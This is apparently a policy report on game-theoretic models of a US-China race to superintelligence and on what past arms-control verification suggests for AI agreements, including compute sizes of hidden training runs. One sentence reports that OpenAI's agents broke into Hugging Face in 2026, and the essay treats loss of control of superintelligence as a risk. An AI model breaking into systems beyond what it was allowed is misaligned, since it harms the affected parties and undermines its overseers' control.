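Game theorists simplify such a situation to two choices, holding back or racing, and give each side a payoff for every combination. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Researchers at the American institute RAND developed the dilemma in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

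The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag together. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so he has no reason to leave unless he fears that someone else will. The table gives one side's payoff in each game, and in a prisoner's dilemma with a much larger prize.

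| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with a huge prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| This side races alone | 3 | 5 | 50 |
| This side holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The government therefore does better by holding back if *p* is above 2/3. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at any probability. Trust doesn't solve the problem there, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back.

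Inspection can solve this problem. Suppose the other side starts racing as soon as it detects cheating, which leaves the cheater with 2. If the chance of detection is *d*, the expected payoff from cheating is 2*d* + 5(1 − *d*). This falls to 4, the payoff from complying, when *d* is 1/3, so a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If undetected cheating yields 50 instead of 5, the chance has to be 46/48, or about 96%.

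Repetition also helps, and Jervis recommended dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones. If the two sides play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, a side that cheats gains 1 in the first round and then loses 2 in every round in which the other side races in response, so one such round more than cancels the gain. But with a prize of 50, it takes 23 such rounds, and a state that had won lasting dominance would not need to worry about later rounds.

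A decisive advantage makes restraint harder in two further ways. Detection limits a cheat's payoff to 2 only if the other side still has time to catch up, so late detection deters much less. Misplaced trust also does far more harm. If holding back alone left a country at its rival's mercy, with a payoff of −50 instead of 0, the two-thirds confidence needed in the assurance game would rise to 98%. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He quotes American supporters of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, who warned that if the Russians got it first, catastrophe would be "all but certain". Their opponents thought the United States was strong enough to survive a temporary Soviet lead.

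### Racing to the precipice

These games leave out the possibility that the winner's AI goes wrong and harms everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) focuses on that danger. In its model, each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, it has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

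A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff depends on the enmity between them, and at full enmity it is 0, the same as for a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own level.

The teams can be safest when they know least about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the model gives no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to move faster, but it usually loses to a stronger and more careful team. When both teams can see that they are almost level, the leader has to sacrifice safety to stay ahead.

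More information about rivals can sometimes reduce the danger. With half the enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they also know their rivals'. Nobody can measure enmity between Washington and Beijing on this scale, so these percentages are not forecasts. They do show that openness can reduce or increase the risk, depending on how hostile and how evenly matched the rivals are.

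In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the state with the higher score always wins. In their model, a small lead only improves a state's chances of finishing first, by an amount they call decisiveness. This is separate from how much the winner can then do to the loser. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains little and both states are careful. In their main simulation, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness was high.

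Their historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance can explain only part of the build-up.

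The models are especially relevant to agreements on advance notice of large training runs, which would tell each side how far along the other was. That knowledge should calm both sides early in a contest, when nobody knows what will work, but it might encourage them to cut corners near the end of a close race. Neither model includes an agreement, however, so they don't show what would happen if the notice came with a limit on how fast or how far each side could go.

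### The Manhattan trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to be first to artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, replied the following month. They accept, for the sake of argument, what supporters of a race assume, and try to show that the same assumptions make racing a mistake. Their argument has six steps:

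1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which includes the ability to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. States understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack or sabotage it, or steal the results. It would leave the project alone only if it did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself.
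4. An AI that could defeat the great powers' armed forces would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Its abilities would also have to grow very suddenly to give such an advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
5. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country and could end democracy there.
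6. Each state would therefore rather hold back as long as the other does. This makes the race an assurance game, and imperfect verification is enough to keep the peace.

The third step is partly plausible. Iran's drones have already shown that data centres are easy to hit, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. But an attack on American data centres could start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman answer that a government might gamble on a limited strike, perhaps a cyberattack, if it thought the alternative was permanent defeat. The danger also depends on the rival discovering the cheating, so it does less to deter a state that expects to keep its cheating secret.

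The fifth step has a different weakness, because the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would gain the power. A president or general secretary might welcome an outcome that his citizens would consider a disaster.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the chance of losing control, on which Katzke and Futerman take no position. Suppose a government values dominance at 50, loss of control at −50 and joint restraint at 4. Racing alone then has a higher expected value than joint restraint unless the chance of losing control is above 46%. Under their second premise, Katzke and Futerman could fairly reply that a state that only wants to survive would value dominance less. But such a state may still want dominance as insurance, since it cannot know who will govern its rival in twenty years.

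They also give an example in which racing remains rational. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build superintelligence. An agreement would be meant to prevent this by lowering the 20% chance.

The amount of trust that restraint requires depends on values they chose for illustration. They give joint restraint 10, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and restraint alone 0, so a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least about an 11% chance that the other will too. But restraint alone could leave a government at the mercy of a state with a decisive advantage, which their own premises treat as a worst case. If restraint alone is worth −50, the required confidence rises to 86%. If joint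 racing is also nearly that bad, at −40, the figure falls to 56%. Their argument shows that racing could be disastrous for everyone, but not that a little trust is enough to justify restraint.

### How bad would a disaster have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when the game changes from one type to the other. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In their winner-take-all version with two evenly matched states, racing is the only stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

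A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win instead of nothing, the two thresholds become about 0.8 and 5.9 under the same formulas.

If both states "pause" in the model, one of them still wins the contest, but does so safely. The model therefore compares a reckless race with a careful one, rather than with a halt in development. The 15% is a rough figure drawn from surveys of researchers. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

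In this model, a state with a large lead is willing to be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the follower is tempted to take risks to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a milder conclusion with another model: if the follower is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, it will not use a risky technology until it has caught up. The leader might also get the follower to hold back through a bargain like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the follower gives up one technology and receives some of the leader's other discoveries. China might prefer this to a cap that gave it nothing in return.

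### A lasting monopoly or a temporary lead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and predicted that states which have it will completely dominate those that don't. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. For such an advantage to last, the leader would have to keep extending its lead. The usual explanation is that AI would take over AI research, so the side with the better system would also improve faster.

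Katzke and Futerman doubt that slower progress would have this effect. Rivals would see it coming and could interfere, and the knowledge would spread across borders before anyone had turned it into overwhelming force. Rivals could also steal the model's weights. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet programme by a year or two.

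Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage very hard to achieve. China has roughly 600 warheads. If an American attack guided by superintelligence destroyed or intercepted 99% of them, six would be left, and few presidents would accept the loss of six cities. AI might help to find submarines, disable launch systems or design better interceptors, but the leading country would still have to build and deploy the sensors and interceptors, probably within the months before its rival had similar AI. A superintelligence that could disable the arsenal with cyberattacks alone would avoid this delay, but the leading country could never safely test whether the attack would work.

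China's record of catching up within months is evidence against a lasting monopoly on today's kind of AI. It is weaker evidence about AI that does most of the AI research itself, because the leader might then improve faster than others could copy it. A temporary lead can still be valuable, since a few months of superior hacking could expose many secrets. But if the lead is only temporary, the gain from cheating looks closer to 5 than 50, and an agreement could work with far less than perfect verification.

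### Which game do governments think they are in?

Governments act on what they believe they would gain by leading in AI, whether or not they are right. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". The post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the writer Hunter Ash's 2026 claim that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button", but disputes that racing is best whatever the other side does.

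Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, questions whether the race exists. He calls it "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 book chapter, and he and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of a race could help to start one. The United States and China do compete for better AI, more chips and more customers. But they are in a race to superintelligence only if both are pursuing it, and there is little evidence that the Chinese government is. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, used the Alibaba chief executive's plans for superintelligence to argue against a pause. Those plans are much weaker evidence of the Politburo's aims than of Alibaba's.

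The evidence that the United States is racing to superintelligence is also mixed. Katzke and Futerman judged in December 2024 that the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI had not yet influenced policy much, and that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead. Two governments that each want to stay strong can still start racing to superintelligence if each becomes convinced that the other already has.

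In 1903, the British army considered a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would. The argument that "if we don't build it, they will" also leaves out that possibility.

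A government may also have tactical reasons to call the race unstoppable. If the worst outcome for everyone is that both sides race, the game is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A side that convinces its rival it will never swerve can force the rival to give way. Jervis lists pretending not to understand the situation among the tactics for doing this. An official who insists that nothing can slow his country down may be bluffing, but the other side would take a great risk by relying on that.

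Assuming that every rival is merely frightened would be equally risky. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances that they could settle, which Jervis counts as the opposite mistake. American and Chinese officials have to guard against both errors without knowing much about each other's most advanced projects.

### Companies, other countries and accidents

Most of these models treat a country as one decision-maker, but American companies compete with each other as well as with China. A company that loses customers to a domestic rival will feel that pressure long before it feels any foreign threat. A government could sincerely hold back while one of its companies secretly carried on, and the other government would see only a broken promise. Roussel and colleagues add that elections every four years give American leaders a reason to prefer quick results.

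Additional countries also make restraint harder. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, at full enmity and with capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk when nobody knows anyone's capability is zero with two teams and 60% with five. If teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be strong and therefore careful. Additional hunters also make cooperation harder in a stag hunt if one deserter is enough to spoil it. If each of four other hunters is 90% likely to stay, and they decide independently, the chance that all four stay is about 66%, just below the two-thirds needed in the assurance game above.

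Race models usually treat accidents as a single disaster caused by the winner at the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. In one case, the states are full enemies, neither knows its capability, and both contribute equally to overall safety. A state that would have taken some risk even if only the winner's care mattered then chooses exactly half the safety level it would have chosen under that condition. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared dangers that build up during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

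OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, before anyone had won the race. Governments can learn from such accidents, but game-theory models in which the race is run only once leave out this learning. An accident that frightened Washington and Beijing without doing lasting harm could make both see losing control as a worse outcome, and so move them towards an assurance game. If the accident harmed only one of them, and its leaders mistook it for an attack, they might race faster.

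## What does past arms control with these states show?

The United States has joined arms-control agreements with all four states, with mixed results. The Soviet Union secretly broke a treaty that had no inspectors. North Korea worked around a freeze while inspectors were monitoring it. The United States left a deal with Iran even though inspectors said Iran was complying. Limits have held best when states could count large objects or watch known sites, and when both sides still wanted the agreement. Data centres are large and fairly easy to find, but much of what states would need to check under an AI agreement happens inside them.

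### Why states refuse inspectors

According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), two states that arm against each other often end up much poorer and no safer, so an agreement to arm less should suit both. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because the inspections needed to verify them can also expose a state's military weaknesses. For example, a visit to check that a base has no banned missiles may show the inspectors how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each state fears secret cheating, is not enough, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

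In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. A deal works only if the watcher is likely enough to detect cheating but does not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and attack. Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to detect cheating. If only intrusive inspection would catch it, and would also leave the inspected state exposed to attack, no deal is possible, even if both states would prefer one.

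For a deal without inspectors, leaving out a small discount for delay, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt before it succeeds. S is the reward for compliance that a cheating state would lose, G is what it would gain by becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.1. If λ is 10%, cheating is deterred when τ is at least 39%. If λ is 15%, τ must be at least 65%. If λ is 25%, even certain detection would not deter cheating. Weapons that take years to build are therefore much easier to limit than those a state could finish before anyone reacts.

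Iraq is the worst example. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which had hidden his weapons programmes and guarded his life. He obstructed these searches because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had banned weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. The officials' suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had hidden real programmes for years after 1991.

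A state can have as much reason to hide weakness as strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips than outsiders believe might oppose inspections for the same reason. The interwar naval treaties needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch.

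### Silos, germs and data centres

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) score 24 kinds of weapon technology on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector would learn beyond the technology itself.

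| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Missile silos: limits that satellites could check | Warships: limits that spies could check |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel plants: limits with intrusive inspection | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons: almost no limits, and none with good checks |

A technology's position in this table can change. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch pads for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted inspectors and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and stood on well-known pads. The Americans dropped their demand, and the two sides agreed to limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both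 explanations are probably right, because sharper satellite photographs help only if missiles and space rockets look different.

Biotechnology is at the other extreme. Daley points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The factory around it may also contain many trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone" as biotechnology and expect attempts to control it to fail. This is a forecast in their conclusion, since AI was not one of the technologies they studied. They have in mind military AI systems whose purpose is hidden in their code. A drone that needs only a software setting to attack without human control fits that description well. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. They are easy to find, but the same cluster may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

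A cap on every training run would avoid part of the difficulty, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. They would still have to tell one forbidden run from thousands of permitted jobs. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should restrict the use of technologies in the dead zone rather than their possession. They admit that nobody could then respond until the damage was done.

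### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug industry that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

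In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union the following year of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to reciprocal visits with the United States and Britain. The arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to the visiting teams.

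The case fits both theories, since the work was easy to disguise and outsiders could not inspect it. Mistrust also played a part. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had assumed the American programme was still running, although President Nixon had ended it in 1969. Subsequent negotiations to add inspectors failed because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

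### Missiles that inspectors could count

American satellites caught the Soviet Union breaking the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles and allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 the satellites photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Arms-control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, sensors and intelligence of its own that a state uses to check an agreement without the other side's help.

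The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on lorries that could move at night, so verifying the ban required inspections. In the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in America's most secret factories. Coe and Vaynman describe a much narrower solution, in which inspectors watched the gate of one missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

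Domestic politics mattered as well as the sensor. The Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that its generals used secrecy mostly to hide their own inefficiency. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that such domestic changes can make heavily inspected agreements possible, because a state that had expected deception takes a calculated risk.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had planned, and the breach came afterwards. American officials say Russia tested a new cruise missile, the 9M729, to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles. They say Russia then tested it to shorter ranges from a mobile launcher, and that the two sets of tests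 together allowed it to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Washington made its accusation public in 2014 but never published the full intelligence. Russia first denied that the missile existed and later said its range was 480 kilometres. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected the charge, but in August 2019, about two weeks after it left the treaty, it fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

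New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged data and thousands of notifications about missile movements. President Biden extended the treaty unconditionally for five years in 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. It still promised to keep to the treaty's limits.

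Russia seems to have mostly kept to New START's limits. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile, and in January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* reports that Trump wants "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China.

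### North Korea's frozen reactor

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived in 1992 and found from samples that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty.

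The Agreed Framework of October 1994 settled the crisis for a time. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and organised a consortium to build two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, and the plutonium freeze held for eight years.

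Meanwhile, North Korea bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Centrifuges enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, and can run in an ordinary-looking hall without much electricity. American intelligence pieced together evidence of the purchases, and American officials confronted the North Koreans in October 2002. Washington then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The United States had not kept its side of the deal very well either. The first power reactor was due in 2003, but the consortium only began pouring concrete for it in August 2002.

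A state that let inspectors into its largest data centres could cheat in the same way, by moving forbidden work to smaller ones. Washington responded to North Korea's cheating by cutting off the oil within weeks, and North Korea restarted the plutonium plant that inspectors had kept shut. This quick response casts doubt on the common complaint that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, makes that argument, and the INF Treaty supports it, since the United States left five years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation.

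### Iran's 2015 deal

Iran had a history of hiding nuclear plants. An opposition group exposed one at Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders revealed another, dug into a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China was therefore unusually strict. It limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and enrichment to 3.67%, against roughly 90% for a typical weapon. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants and could follow uranium from the mine onwards. If they suspected an undeclared site, Iran could delay them for at most 24 days.

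American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Breakout is a quick move from apparent compliance to a prohibited capability, before others can respond. Here it meant enriching enough uranium for one bomb.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's limits, apart from two small overruns in its stock of heavy water, which Iran corrected. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal anyway in May 2018, objecting that important limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them openly in July 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

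Vaynman and Volpe think states accept nuclear inspections because the inspectors learn little about the rest of their armed forces. They acknowledge that inspections could help an enemy target the nuclear plants themselves. That was the danger that mattered for Iran, whose enrichment plants, including Natanz, were bombed by Israel and the United States in June 2025. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping their enemies, though they offered little public proof, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. A government asked to list its largest data centres will probably fear that the list could be used to target them.

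### China's treaties

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. Its record on exports is worse. In the early 1990s it promised to follow international guidelines on missile technology, but in 1993 the United States imposed sanctions because Chinese firms had supplied missile equipment to Pakistan.

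China has been more open to inspection than its reputation suggests. International inspectors have visited its chemical plants hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed its declared chemical weapons, but a few grams in a secret laboratory are much harder to find. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and six months later someone used a Russian-developed nerve agent against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

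China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces. It has over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and it wants them to make deep cuts first. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). A common ceiling of 1,000 would require the United States and Russia to scrap at least four-fifths of their arsenals while China kept building, but a freeze at today's numbers would keep China far behind.

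Limits on AI would raise the same problem, because a freeze on chips would keep China behind, while an equal cap on the size of each training run would bind the Americans first. Japan accepted a lower naval limit in 1922 and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, which suggests that an unequal ratio may not last even after both sides sign.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. In the last of the four points in Xinhua's text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The text contains no limits and no date for the first session, and it does not mention AI.

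Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Ronald Reagan first used the sentence about nuclear war in 1984, and he and Gorbachev jointly adopted it in 1985. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days it put its nuclear forces on special alert.

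The promised dialogue could still be useful. In the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026), Bonnie Glaser considers talks on reducing risks more achievable than cuts, and lists crisis communication, nuclear doctrine and the dangers of new technologies as possible subjects. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed a three-way crisis-communication mechanism. This would not require China to accept numerical limits, and it would give the three governments a place to discuss AI in nuclear command, which Russia has not yet addressed in any joint statement with the other two.

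### American withdrawals

The United States has openly left four of these agreements since 2002.

| Agreement | US exit | Main American reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 2002 | It wanted defences against states such as North Korea | Russia dropped the START II treaty on multiple-warhead missiles |
| Iran deal | 2018 | Limits expired and left out missiles | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
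| INF Treaty | 2019 | Russia's 9M729; China was free to build such missiles | Russia declared a moratorium, then ended it in 2025 |
| Open Skies, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights | 2020 | Russia restricted some flights | Russia left in 2021 |

Unlike the Soviet Union with its biological programme, the United States announced these exits, and the three treaties allowed withdrawal after notice. Russia had already broken the INF Treaty, according to the United States and NATO, but Iran was complying with the nuclear deal when Trump withdrew from it.

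The other governments cite this record. In March 2018, Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the end of the ABM Treaty. In the *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations* (2022), Russia and China blamed the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty for raising tension and distrust. Iranian leaders cite the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 as proof that Washington does not keep its word. North Korean officials prefer to cite Libya, whose leader gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and died in a NATO-backed uprising in 2011.

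Some of this is self-serving, particularly from Russia, but the practical difficulty is real. The Agreed Framework and the Iran deal were political commitments that never went to the Senate as treaties, so a later president could easily drop them. The AI understandings of 2026 have even less formal backing, and a Chinese official would be right to question whether they will last once a new presidential term begins in January 2029.

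### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A state can prove that it has destroyed a missile, but not that it has deleted every copy of an AI model, so agreements on training have to take effect before the model exists.

The limits on Iran gave other governments about a year to respond, whereas a large training run can finish in weeks or months. If monitors discover the run after someone has copied the model, the monitoring system "provides information, not a warning", in Daley's words. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, λ would be high, and even good detection fails to deter when λ is high.

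A limit on AI computation would also become outdated faster than a limit on nuclear material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that figure has stayed useful for decades because the underlying physics doesn't change. But better methods steadily reduce the computation needed for a given AI ability. If that amount halved every year, then after five years a fixed cap would allow a model that had once needed 32 times as much computation. Negotiators would have to lower the cap repeatedly, and each revision could start a new dispute.

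The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent than the missile treaties for technology in private hands, because many of the plants its inspectors visit belong to companies. Those companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and AI developers would presumably do the same.

Daley notes that some Cold War strategic agreements also rested partly on both sides' acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability. By the 1970s, leaders in Washington and Moscow mostly accepted that neither side could win a nuclear war by building more missiles. American and Chinese leaders have reached no such conclusion about AI, and the Americans still have a lead that many of them hope to extend.

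## How could compliance be checked, and where would the checks fail?

States could probably check a limit on the largest training runs after a few years of preparation, but they would struggle to check a limit on small ones. The largest runs need tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. A smaller run may need only a few hundred, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

Under Daley's hypothetical agreement, the United States and China would declare their largest training runs and let each other monitor them. It is a good test case because it would require so little of them. Each country's laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and large data centres to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run by both governments would compare the records with a list of chips and request access if something looked wrong.

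*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four checks: whether declared work happened as described, whether it complied with the rules, whether known data centres are doing undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres. A cheat would exploit the weakest check, so three excellent checks add little if the fourth is poor.

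### The size of a secret run

In a typical large training run, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed. (The draft treaty's estimate for sixteen H100s assumes the full speed, so it is about two and a half times higher.) At the 40% rate, one chip performs about 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

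| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

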